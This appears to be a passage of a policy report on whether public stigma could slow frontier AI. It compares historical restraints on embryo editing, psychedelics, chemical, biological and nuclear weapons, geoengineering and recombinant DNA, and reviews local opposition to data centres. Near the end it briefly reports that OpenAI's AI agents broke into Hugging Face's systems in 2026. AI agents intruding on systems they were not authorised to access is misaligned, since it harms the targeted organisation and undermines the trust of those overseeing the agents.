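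Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics in New York. When NPR visited in September 2026, her staff were testing gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. She asked the reporters to keep the laboratory's address secret for security reasons. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any experiment with edited embryos.

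The prohibition has therefore stopped pregnancies, or at least public ones, for about seven years, while laboratory research has continued legally. Stigma probably doesn't explain all of that delay, because most scientists still think it is too early to make babies this way, and a cautious regulator would have made companies wait for years anyway. The effect of stigma is clearer in the FDA ban, which stops the agency from reviewing applications and so from approving even a safe treatment. The taboo will face its first serious test since 2018 if someone produces a healthy child abroad, as the bioethicist Alta Charo fears when she speaks of "genome-editing tourism".

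### Psychedelic research

Psychedelic drugs, such as LSD and the psilocybin found in magic mushrooms, change perception and mood for several hours. Between 1950 and 1965 more than 40,000 people received LSD, according to *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency*. Psychiatrists tried it as a treatment for alcoholism, depression and the fear of death. Then Timothy Leary, a psychologist who left Harvard in 1963, urged young Americans to take it as a sacrament. Millions of people came to associate it with dropouts, suicides and eventually the murders by Charles Manson's followers. The United States put LSD in its most restricted class of drugs in 1970.

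The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* extended the prohibition to most of the world. It requires governments to forbid all use of the most restricted drugs, except by authorised people in approved institutions for scientific and "very limited medical purposes". The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the convention, which now has 184 parties, according to the United Nations.

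The treaty did not ban research, and its preamble calls scientific and medical use "indispensable", but research nearly disappeared. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of studies on effects that last from a day to a month after a dose, found seven suitable articles from 1958 to 1971, none from the next 27 years, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. The gap is too wide to be an accident, although the count is small, the subject is narrow, and some trials continued in the 1970s.

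*Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* blames prohibition for the abandonment of early therapeutic research on psychedelics. Wayne Hall, an Australian specialist in drug policy, disagrees. In *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?* (2021), he argues that several causes worked together and that two important ones were unrelated to the war on drugs.

Stricter rules for all medicines were one reason psychedelic research declined. Until 1962, American doctors could give their patients almost any unapproved drug as research. Then thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in Europe and Australia, and Congress began to require proof of safety and effectiveness from controlled trials. In such a trial, some patients receive the drug and others a dummy treatment, and nobody should know who received which, but patients given LSD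 can usually tell. *Efficacy and enlightenment* (2012), a history of the episode, gives these difficulties as much weight as the controversy over recreational use. *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* (2017) adds that many investigators did not meet the new standards.

The other cause was that better trials gave worse results. Early enthusiasts reported that half their alcoholic patients were still sober 6 to 12 months after taking LSD. Randomised trials found no difference between treated and untreated patients after 12 to 18 months (Hall, *The 21st Century Revival of Therapeutic Research on Classic Psychedelic Drugs*). A field can shrink because its main idea looks wrong, and observers may later mistake that for suppression.

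However, some of Hall's own evidence supports Miller. In 1965 Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it to ordinary clinicians because press reports of psychoses and suicides were hurting its reputation. It continued to supply federally funded researchers in universities and hospitals. Senior scientists advised younger ones to avoid the subject for the sake of their careers. Stigma therefore affected both the supplier and talent chokepoints without legal compulsion. The timing also fits, since medical journal articles on LSD turned from mostly favourable to mostly unfavourable around 1968, two years before the federal ban. But federal funding continued until the mid-1970s. The last large programme, in Maryland, closed in 1979 after a scandal over secret LSD experiments by the Army and the CIA and a dispute within the research group.

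The revival of psychedelic research is a better guide to the effect of the law than the decline. LSD and psilocybin are still in the most restricted class, but clinical research resumed in the 1990s and grew quickly after 2006, so the law alone cannot have caused the gap. The field had gained a small group of well-qualified researchers who knew how to run modern trials, and philanthropists, several from Silicon Valley, who were willing to fund them. The researchers also managed the stigma by mostly choosing psilocybin over LSD, partly because it was free of what Hall calls "countercultural baggage", and by publicly advising people not to take psychedelics for fun.

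Psychedelics are now a commercial business. The FDA turned down a therapy based on MDMA, a related drug, in 2024, but in the summer of 2026 the drug company Eli Lilly paid $3.8 billion for a developer of psychedelic treatments, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive*. Another company has had success with LSD in two late-stage trials, for depression and for anxiety. In November Compass Pathways completed its application to sell psilocybin for depression that resists other treatment. Approval is possible in 2027, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, though officials would also have to move the drug to a less restricted class.

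An approval in 2027 would come 57 years after the American ban. Stigma and drug law together account for only part of that gap, and nobody has measured how much. Psychiatrists in 1970 also had weak results, no good way to keep patients from knowing whether they had received the drug, and no company with a patent worth defending. The new trials suggest there was something useful to find, but they don't show that researchers would have found it in the 1970s.

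Meanwhile, people went on taking LSD and mushrooms illegally. Public alarm about recreational use did more damage to research than to the illegal trade, because scientists need a licence, a legal supplier and a good reputation, which drug dealers can do without. Frontier AI developers, like scientists, depend on legal permission, legal suppliers and their reputation.

### Chemical weapons

Weapons are a harder test of whether stigma can restrain rival countries, because they offer one country power over another, which cloning, embryo editing and psychedelic research did not.

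In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price traced the prohibition on gas to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments promised not to fire shells designed to spread it. No army had an effective weapon of this kind, so they gave up little. Both sides broke the promise in the First World War, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas again. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe burned each other's cities but did not use their large stocks of gas on the battlefield.

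Deterrence could explain this restraint, since each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. It also fits Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan's use of it in China, because their opponents could not respond with gas. Price accepted that fear of retaliation mattered, but he also thought the taboo was part of how states that called themselves civilised treated one another. That would leave people they looked down on unprotected, so his explanation fits these cases too.

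Low military value is another possible explanation. Gas drifts with the wind, masks protect trained troops, and an attacker has to advance through the poison. Price argued that armies never learned to use gas well partly because many officers found it distasteful and the treaties discouraged preparation. If so, the stigma was partly responsible for the weapon's low value, and historians cannot neatly separate the effects of the two.

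The 1925 rule clearly did not stop research. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and British chemists found the deadlier VX family in the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union then built up tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Governments agreed to give up possession only in 1993, after the Cold War, and countries with nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones did not sacrifice much by doing so. This time governments created an inspectorate, and by 2023 member states had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

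The best-known breach was Syria's. In August 2013 government forces fired sarin into suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. When the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later used chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Assad's government always denied responsibility, which suggests it recognised the norm, just as the United States did when it felt obliged to explain its landmines in Korea. But a strong taboo, a binding treaty, inspectors and two rounds of American missile strikes failed to restrain a government fighting for survival.

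The breach did not lead to widespread use by other countries, although the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using a choking agent in Ukraine. A norm can apparently survive a violation that most governments condemn. But if one developer broke a norm against frontier training, condemning it afterwards would not remove the model.

### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons. They also thought it dangerous to develop weapons that poorer countries could copy. Three years later the superpowers agreed on a convention that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, though it has no inspectors. Unusually, the convention covers development and not just use, which makes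 it the closest precedent for a ban on frontier training.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases for the military. At its height, the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. It seems to have been the largest in history, and most of its growth came after the ban.

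Soviet work on biological weapons was easy to hide because the same buildings, fermenters and microbiologists can make vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years Western scientists disagreed about whether to believe them. The outside world got its first detailed account of the weapons programme in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

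Soviet officials appear to have told themselves, and their scientists, that the Americans must be cheating too. Because the treaty had no inspections, they had no way to learn otherwise. The treaty also made cheating potentially more rewarding, since a country that cheats while its rival complies gains an advantage it would not have in an open race.

Stigma could hardly affect the scientists involved, because their neighbours did not know what they did and the colleagues who knew were in on the secret. The taboo may still have helped to prevent the use of the weapons, though fear of nuclear retaliation and of an epidemic at home would have been good reasons not to use them even without it. The treaty ended open research in the West and left the most dangerous work to a government that was willing to lie.

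### The nuclear taboo

Stigma did even less to stop the building of nuclear weapons. The world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald does argue that a moral taboo, and not only fear, has kept leaders from using them.

Tannenwald looked for occasions when deterrence was weak and read what officials said in private. The United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union during the Korean War, and it fought in Vietnam and Iraq against enemies with none. She found that officials repeatedly mentioned public revulsion and America's moral standing, which they would have had little reason to do if they had cared only about retaliation and military results. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic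 weapons because it was limiting their choices. This is strong evidence, since it shows that the stigma constrained men who did not share it.

Officials also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, the Americans had a limited stock of bombs, saw few good targets, and worried about a wider war with the Soviet Union. Tannenwald does not deny this, but she thinks these reasons were not enough by themselves to explain the restraint. That is a judgement about motives, and another historian could reasonably reject it.

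Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo among the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Survey participants read a fictional news story about terrorists building a nuclear weapon in Syria, then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one. Most of those who still opposed it were mainly worried about setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Because this objection is about consequences, it does not count as absolute opposition by the test that psychologists have applied to GM food and AI.

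In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Close to 60 per cent approved of the bombing.

People answering a survey do not have to live with the decision, and many support a president's choice simply because he has made it. Officials may also feel the taboo more than voters do, through military law and the opinions of allies. So the experiments don't refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is about leaders. They are more damaging to a theory like Miller's, which depends on ordinary people's disgust, because opposition to using nuclear weapons fell sharply once people saw an advantage in it. Similarly, public support for automating jobs rose when Friis and Riley asked people to imagine better AI.

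### Rivals and secret programmes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of their main cautionary tales is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to place all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later, once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. A moral norm that stopped frontier training this year would likewise leave American companies in the lead. Even if China shared the public's disgust at AI, it could suspect the motives of anyone who asked it to stop while it was behind.

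It would also want to know whether the Americans had really stopped. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy say AI is digital and difficult to detect. This is only partly true of frontier AI, because satellites can see a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect frontier AI is less like a nuclear test than like the institutes of Biopreparat, whose buildings were visible but whose weapons work was hidden.

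Suppose that stigma ended all open training, but one government secretly continued with a tenth of the leading developer's compute. By the earlier formula for a single loss, the secret programme would reach the point where the leader stopped in 3.3 years if its compute doubled each year, or in 1.4 years if it grew fivefold each year. The backlash would still have delayed the most capable AI, because the open developers would have moved far ahead in that time. The delay would grow if the secret programme expanded more slowly than they would have, which is likely because it could not sell its models or recruit openly. Outsiders would see no new models and would greatly overestimate the delay.

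Secrecy would not keep the work in one country for long. Soviet spies obtained designs from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, infers that the key ideas of advanced AI would leak even under that level of security. Each government that learned of a rival's programme would have a reason to start its own.

Keeping the secret from the public might be easier. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans first heard of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. AI employees have been much quicker to speak out, but they work for private companies and do not face prison for it. If a government took over frontier training and classified it, foreign intelligence services would probably find out before the public did. The competition that drives the work would then continue, but the public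 would not know enough about the work to stigmatise it.

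## Comparative catalogues of restrained technologies, and the conditions they suggest

Any single history could be an exception, so a few researchers have catalogued many technologies that people delayed, blocked or abandoned, to learn how often restraint happens and what helps it last. Their catalogues are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely, because the researchers mostly started from cases in which somebody held back.

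### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has made the largest collection of cases of restrained technologies. He lists about 160 candidates and says that many of them need much more investigation.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several causes of delay. Sometimes nobody notices an easy invention, such as the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other delays came from bureaucratic infighting, government orders such as Japan's ban on firearms, or earlier investments that favoured a competing design. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because researchers had already put their money and hardware into a different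 approach.

Maas also lists technologies that people deliberately gave up. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but no one built it.

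Moral condemnation seems to explain few of these decisions. Maas finds that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure mattered in "a few cases", while others resulted from cost, political instability or diplomatic haggling.

Some of his examples are also doubtful. He includes Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the Air Force launched the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, who commented on the essay, found this very implausible, because batteries were poor until recently and improved severalfold between 1990 and 2020. Another reader replied that technology and culture are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly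 because they had a short range and no hand crank.

Maas suspects that his list undercounts the cases. Weapons that were built are well known, but cancelled plans get little attention, and people may later assume that they would never have worked. This is plausible, but most projects fail for ordinary reasons, and a historian looking for restraint could easily count some of those failures as examples.

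Governments and companies have found it easier to give up a technology when it needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He doesn't think AI fits this pattern well. AI developers can sell every model they make, and several developers compete. Of these conditions, only public dislike has clearly grown since he wrote.

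AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for other people. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. But ethics boards had little reason to allow them, since people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for forbidding something useful.

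The group mainly doubts whether anyone in its cases was really tempted to go ahead. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. Frontier AI developers expect to keep a good part of the value they create, so they would give up more by holding back.

### Estimates of what protest achieved

Charlie Harrison, who has protested against AI, asked how much protest contributed to restraint in six areas: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops, and ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs). For each outcome, he estimated how many percentage points protest added to its probability.

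| Outcome | Points that Harrison credits to protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of the SCoPEx geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| End of the SPICE geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
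| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Stricter worldwide rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison read about most of these cases for two to five hours each, though he had studied the GM protests for longer. The ranges are his personal judgements.

He originally subtracted from 100 per cent the chance that the outcome would have happened without protests. Suppose a government had a 60 per cent chance of banning something anyway. Once it did so, this measure would credit protesters with the other 40 points. A commenter objected that an event can happen without having been certain. If the protests raised the chance only to 80 per cent, they added 20 points. Harrison accepted this and redefined his measure as

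contribution = P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)

This is the right quantity, but it requires two guesses about history where the old measure needed one.

Taken at face value, his figure for GM crops means that protesters were responsible for an average of 1.8 to 3 years of Europe's six-year halt (30 to 50 per cent). It does not measure the delay elsewhere. His numbers also tend to be lower for more international outcomes. He gives protesters far more credit for stopping a university's experiment than for a treaty, which is discouraging for Miller's theory because a lasting slowdown in AI would probably need several governments to act.

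CFCs are the most successful case of restraint on Harrison's list. In 1974 chemists warned that these chemicals, common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States soon banned most CFC sprays. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production worldwide. Harrison gives much of the credit to scientists who advised the American government, and to the chemical company DuPont's hope of selling replacements. Even acting alone, the United States also stood to gain about $3.5 trillion from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. No government currently thinks halting frontier AI would bring benefits so much larger than the cost.

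### Whether general-purpose technologies always spread

Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) describes a "seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 presses fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in eight years, and the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. He calls nuclear weapons a "very partial and uneasy exception". According to a review from Air University, he counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies in his book that spread worldwide.

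Harrison answers, as Grace did, that a temporary delay can still matter. He also thinks electricity and the printing press are poor guides to AI, because individual tinkerers developed them, whereas a handful of rich companies build frontier models.

Suleyman's list of 24 general-purpose technologies could not include one that opponents blocked early, because people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through the economy. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear energy to power almost everything, including ships, aircraft and cars. If it had, it would probably be on the list.

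The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mitcham and Fuchs's *AI's Wave* reports that Suleyman accepts in his book that people can slow the spread of a technology for a while in some areas. In *From the Page*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage, so he evidently hopes that people can acquire it. By December 2026 he was saying that companies should not build AI they cannot align with human interests, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should* (2026). Saying what companies should do does not withdraw his prediction about what they will do.

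His law also mostly concerns the spread of existing inventions. The question for frontier AI is how soon the next invention will arrive, and we can't work that out from the number of printing presses or engines.

### Two cancelled geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, as volcanoes do. AI Impacts estimates that it could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opponents fear side effects on rainfall and the ozone layer, and worry that governments would use it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

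In September 2011 British researchers announced SPICE, which included a plan to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high. They postponed the test within weeks, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. The researchers cancelled the test the following spring. Their lead scientist cited a conflict of interest rather than the protests. Some of those involved had applied for a patent on similar equipment.

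Harvard's SCoPEx team planned to release a small amount of material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team arranged a flight in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything. Environmental groups and representatives of the Indigenous Saami people objected, and the flight never took place. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team suspended the project in August 2023 and that Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

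Campaigners celebrated the end of the solar geoengineering experiment as a victory (Geoengineering Monitor, *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment*, 2024). The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, said it was time to pursue other kinds of research (Scientific American, *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*). Both accounts may be true, since a scientist whose test has been blocked for two years has good reason to look for other work.

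The economist Gernot Wagner warned that if responsible researchers hold back, this "gives ample room for irresponsible actors" (quoted in Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). The start-up Make Sunsets had already released sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone, and Mexico responded with a ban. But according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, the company says it has now launched 213 balloons, and a better-funded competitor, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million.

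Public money has returned too. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, says that a government-sponsored agency will support five small outdoor experiments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Iceland in October 2026 for a summit on deliberately intervening in the climate, partly because limiting warming to 1.5°C now looks impossible. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), governments and companies increasingly seem to want the technology for strategic advantage. Meanwhile, legislators in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills against geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states have adopted bans, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026).

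The stigma therefore helped keep outdoor tests rare for more than a decade, but it weakened as people came to think they might need the technology. The field it held back was also very small. The world spent about $340 million on this research between 2007 and 2025, an amount Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about three days.

### The pause before Asilomar

Scientists can also restrain themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

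About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research after a strict pause of about seven months. They set stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments and kept a few experiments forbidden. NIH issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, once experience suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared. In 1978 researchers used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria.

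This is probably the best example of researchers in competing laboratories stopping frontier work at the same time. But few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was making money from them yet, and the biologists expected to resume soon. They were worried about safety and did not think the work immoral. Miller instead wants outsiders to shame researchers into leaving, which would probably meet more resistance.

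### What lists of successes cannot show

Maas's list of 160 successes gives no success rate, because nobody has counted the attempts. If opponents have tried to stop 320 technologies, they have succeeded half the time, but if they have tried to stop 3,200, the rate is 5 per cent.

Harrison chose cases in which protesters got at least part of what they wanted, so he left out failures such as the campaign against 5G phone masts. In vitro fertilisation would be a useful addition. Religious leaders and some prominent scientists condemned it in the 1970s, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund its inventors, who carried on with private money. The first baby was born in 1978, and more than ten million have followed. Moral disgust faded once people saw healthy children and grateful parents.

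Most entries in the catalogues also describe a single country. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, but this did not delay the bomb, which already existed. A reader of Maas's essay made much the same point and asked for studies of delay at the international level. The stem cell and nuclear power studies are a start, though the worldwide loss is hard to estimate in both.

### Seven conditions for restraint

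The table compares thirteen cases and frontier AI on seven conditions that might help restraint last. A "yes" always favours restraint. The scores are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Clear victim or warning shot | Few developers | Low payoff | Good substitutes | Easy to detect | Scientists in favour | Rival states agree | How far restraint reached |
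|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worldwide, lasting |
| Births by cloning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Worldwide, lasting |
| Births from edited embryos | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Worldwide since 2018, as far as anyone knows |
| Use of chemical weapons | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Worldwide, with breaches |
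| Use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Worldwide since 1945 |
| Psychedelic research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Most of the world, for a generation |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Most of the world for over a decade, now weakening |
| Early genetic engineering | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worldwide, for seven months |
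| Developing biological weapons | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Broken in secret |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Much of the West, for decades |
| GM crops | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly Europe, since 1998 |
| Embryonic stem cells | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | United States, from 2001 to 2009 |
| Behavioural genetics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Particular projects |
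| **Frontier AI** | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | |

Agreement among rivals is the condition that best separates the cases. All five lasting worldwide restraints had at least partial agreement, and the four local ones at the bottom had none. This is almost true by definition, since a restraint that a capable rival rejects cannot be worldwide, so it is more useful to ask what made agreement possible.

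Substitutes probably helped rivals agree to restraint without giving up much. Manufacturers could replace CFCs, infertile couples had IVF, and generals had other weapons. Scientists' views mattered too. Most of the relevant scientists fought the restraint in three of the four local cases, but in none of the five lasting worldwide ones.

Having few developers and easily detected work does not distinguish the technologies that were restrained worldwide from the rest. Nuclear power and GM crops met both conditions but were restrained only in some regions. People who hope to restrain AI often point out that it has few developers and needs huge, visible data centres. Such conditions make a rule easier to enforce if governments already want it. They matter most when a country could gain a lot by cheating, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

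Frontier AI gets a clear "yes" only for having few developers. Its score on warning shots could rise. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Suleyman said the incident had prompted AI leaders to argue for a closer look at the risks, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. Other scores could also change, as they did for CFCs. Good replacements for most uses of CFCs appeared only after governments began restricting the chemicals, and poorer countries joined the agreement after richer ones offered money and extra time.

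Thirteen cases are too few to settle which conditions matter. Seven conditions with three possible scores can combine in 2,187 ways. The cases are also not independent, since cloning and embryo editing involve the same clinics and much the same taboo. Of the five lasting worldwide successes, three restrain the use of things people already knew how to make. The other two stopped new kinds of birth that few parents wanted and that met no military need. None of the thirteen cases is a lasting worldwide halt to developing something as profitable as frontier AI.

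## Observed effects on computing power and capital: the opposition to data centres

Computing power is probably the input to frontier AI that ordinary people can most easily obstruct, and many have tried. AI developers, or the companies they rent from, need permission to build a data centre. In the United States that decision usually belongs to a town or county board, whose members live near the site and can lose their seats over it. In November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported a data centre for Amazon.

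### Why data centres became the target

Most of the objections are local. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition, lists higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space as common complaints in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Fortune (2026) reports one resident's complaint that consumers, not the developer, pay for grid improvements. According to PBS, developers need so much land that they have moved deep into the countryside, where conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups to defend water and farmland.

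Some of the opposition is moral. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's data centre. They saw it as another case of companies putting dirty industry in Black neighbourhoods without asking residents. But they objected to where companies build and how they treat the neighbours. The same objection would apply equally to an oil refinery, and people can hold it without thinking that training a model is wrong.

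*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) documents that local governments have also imposed moratoria on renewable energy and battery storage. Residents seem to use moratoria against large, unwelcome construction in general. This fits Gallup's finding that opponents of data centres mostly mention resources and pollution. Politicians may still link data centres to wider fears about AI. According to Heatmap, a political committee allied with the Democrats sent the party's congressional offices a guide after the midterms on how to "channel anxieties about AI and data centers".

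The campaign is therefore a good test of whether a backlash can restrict computing power, but a poor test of moral stigma.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for projects that met opposition. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if lawsuits, longer reviews or protests disrupt the schedule while the developer is still seeking approval.

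Data Center Watch found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones in the two years to March 2025. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported a total of at least $156 billion for 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 affected projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gave the lower figures in its title for the second quarter.

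These totals overstate how much computing power the country lost. One $14 billion project in Arizona made up more than three-quarters of the blocked value in the first report. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, after gaining the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the replacement as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked. Another developer withdrew a $500 million project in Virginia, then proposed a smaller building on the same site. Local authorities had already approved some of the projects listed as delayed.

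Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". A developer that withdraws because it cannot find a power supply or a tenant may also be glad to have people attribute the withdrawal to protests.

Another tracker, Relae, counted far fewer projects. It recorded 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). That implies about eight in the second quarter, when Data Center Watch counted 45. Much of the gap probably consists of projects that were delayed but not cancelled.

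### State pauses and the November votes

In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide pause on data centres, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Her order stops state permits for data centres above a certain size for up to a year while officials write standards for them. AI advocates feared that the order would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*), but one of the next governors to act was a Republican.

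On 3 August Greg Abbott of Texas halted new grid connections for data centres until regulators completed an audit, according to McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm. In September the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits for data centres. Texas has more planned capacity than any other state, so these were potentially the most serious restrictions in the country. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) reports that the regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November at Abbott's request, two weeks after he lost his bid for re-election. The pause on grid connections continues, and the audit is due by 10 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for Texans.

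On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count for the whole year in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters merely declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry lost nearly all of these contests even though, by an opposition group's estimate, technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

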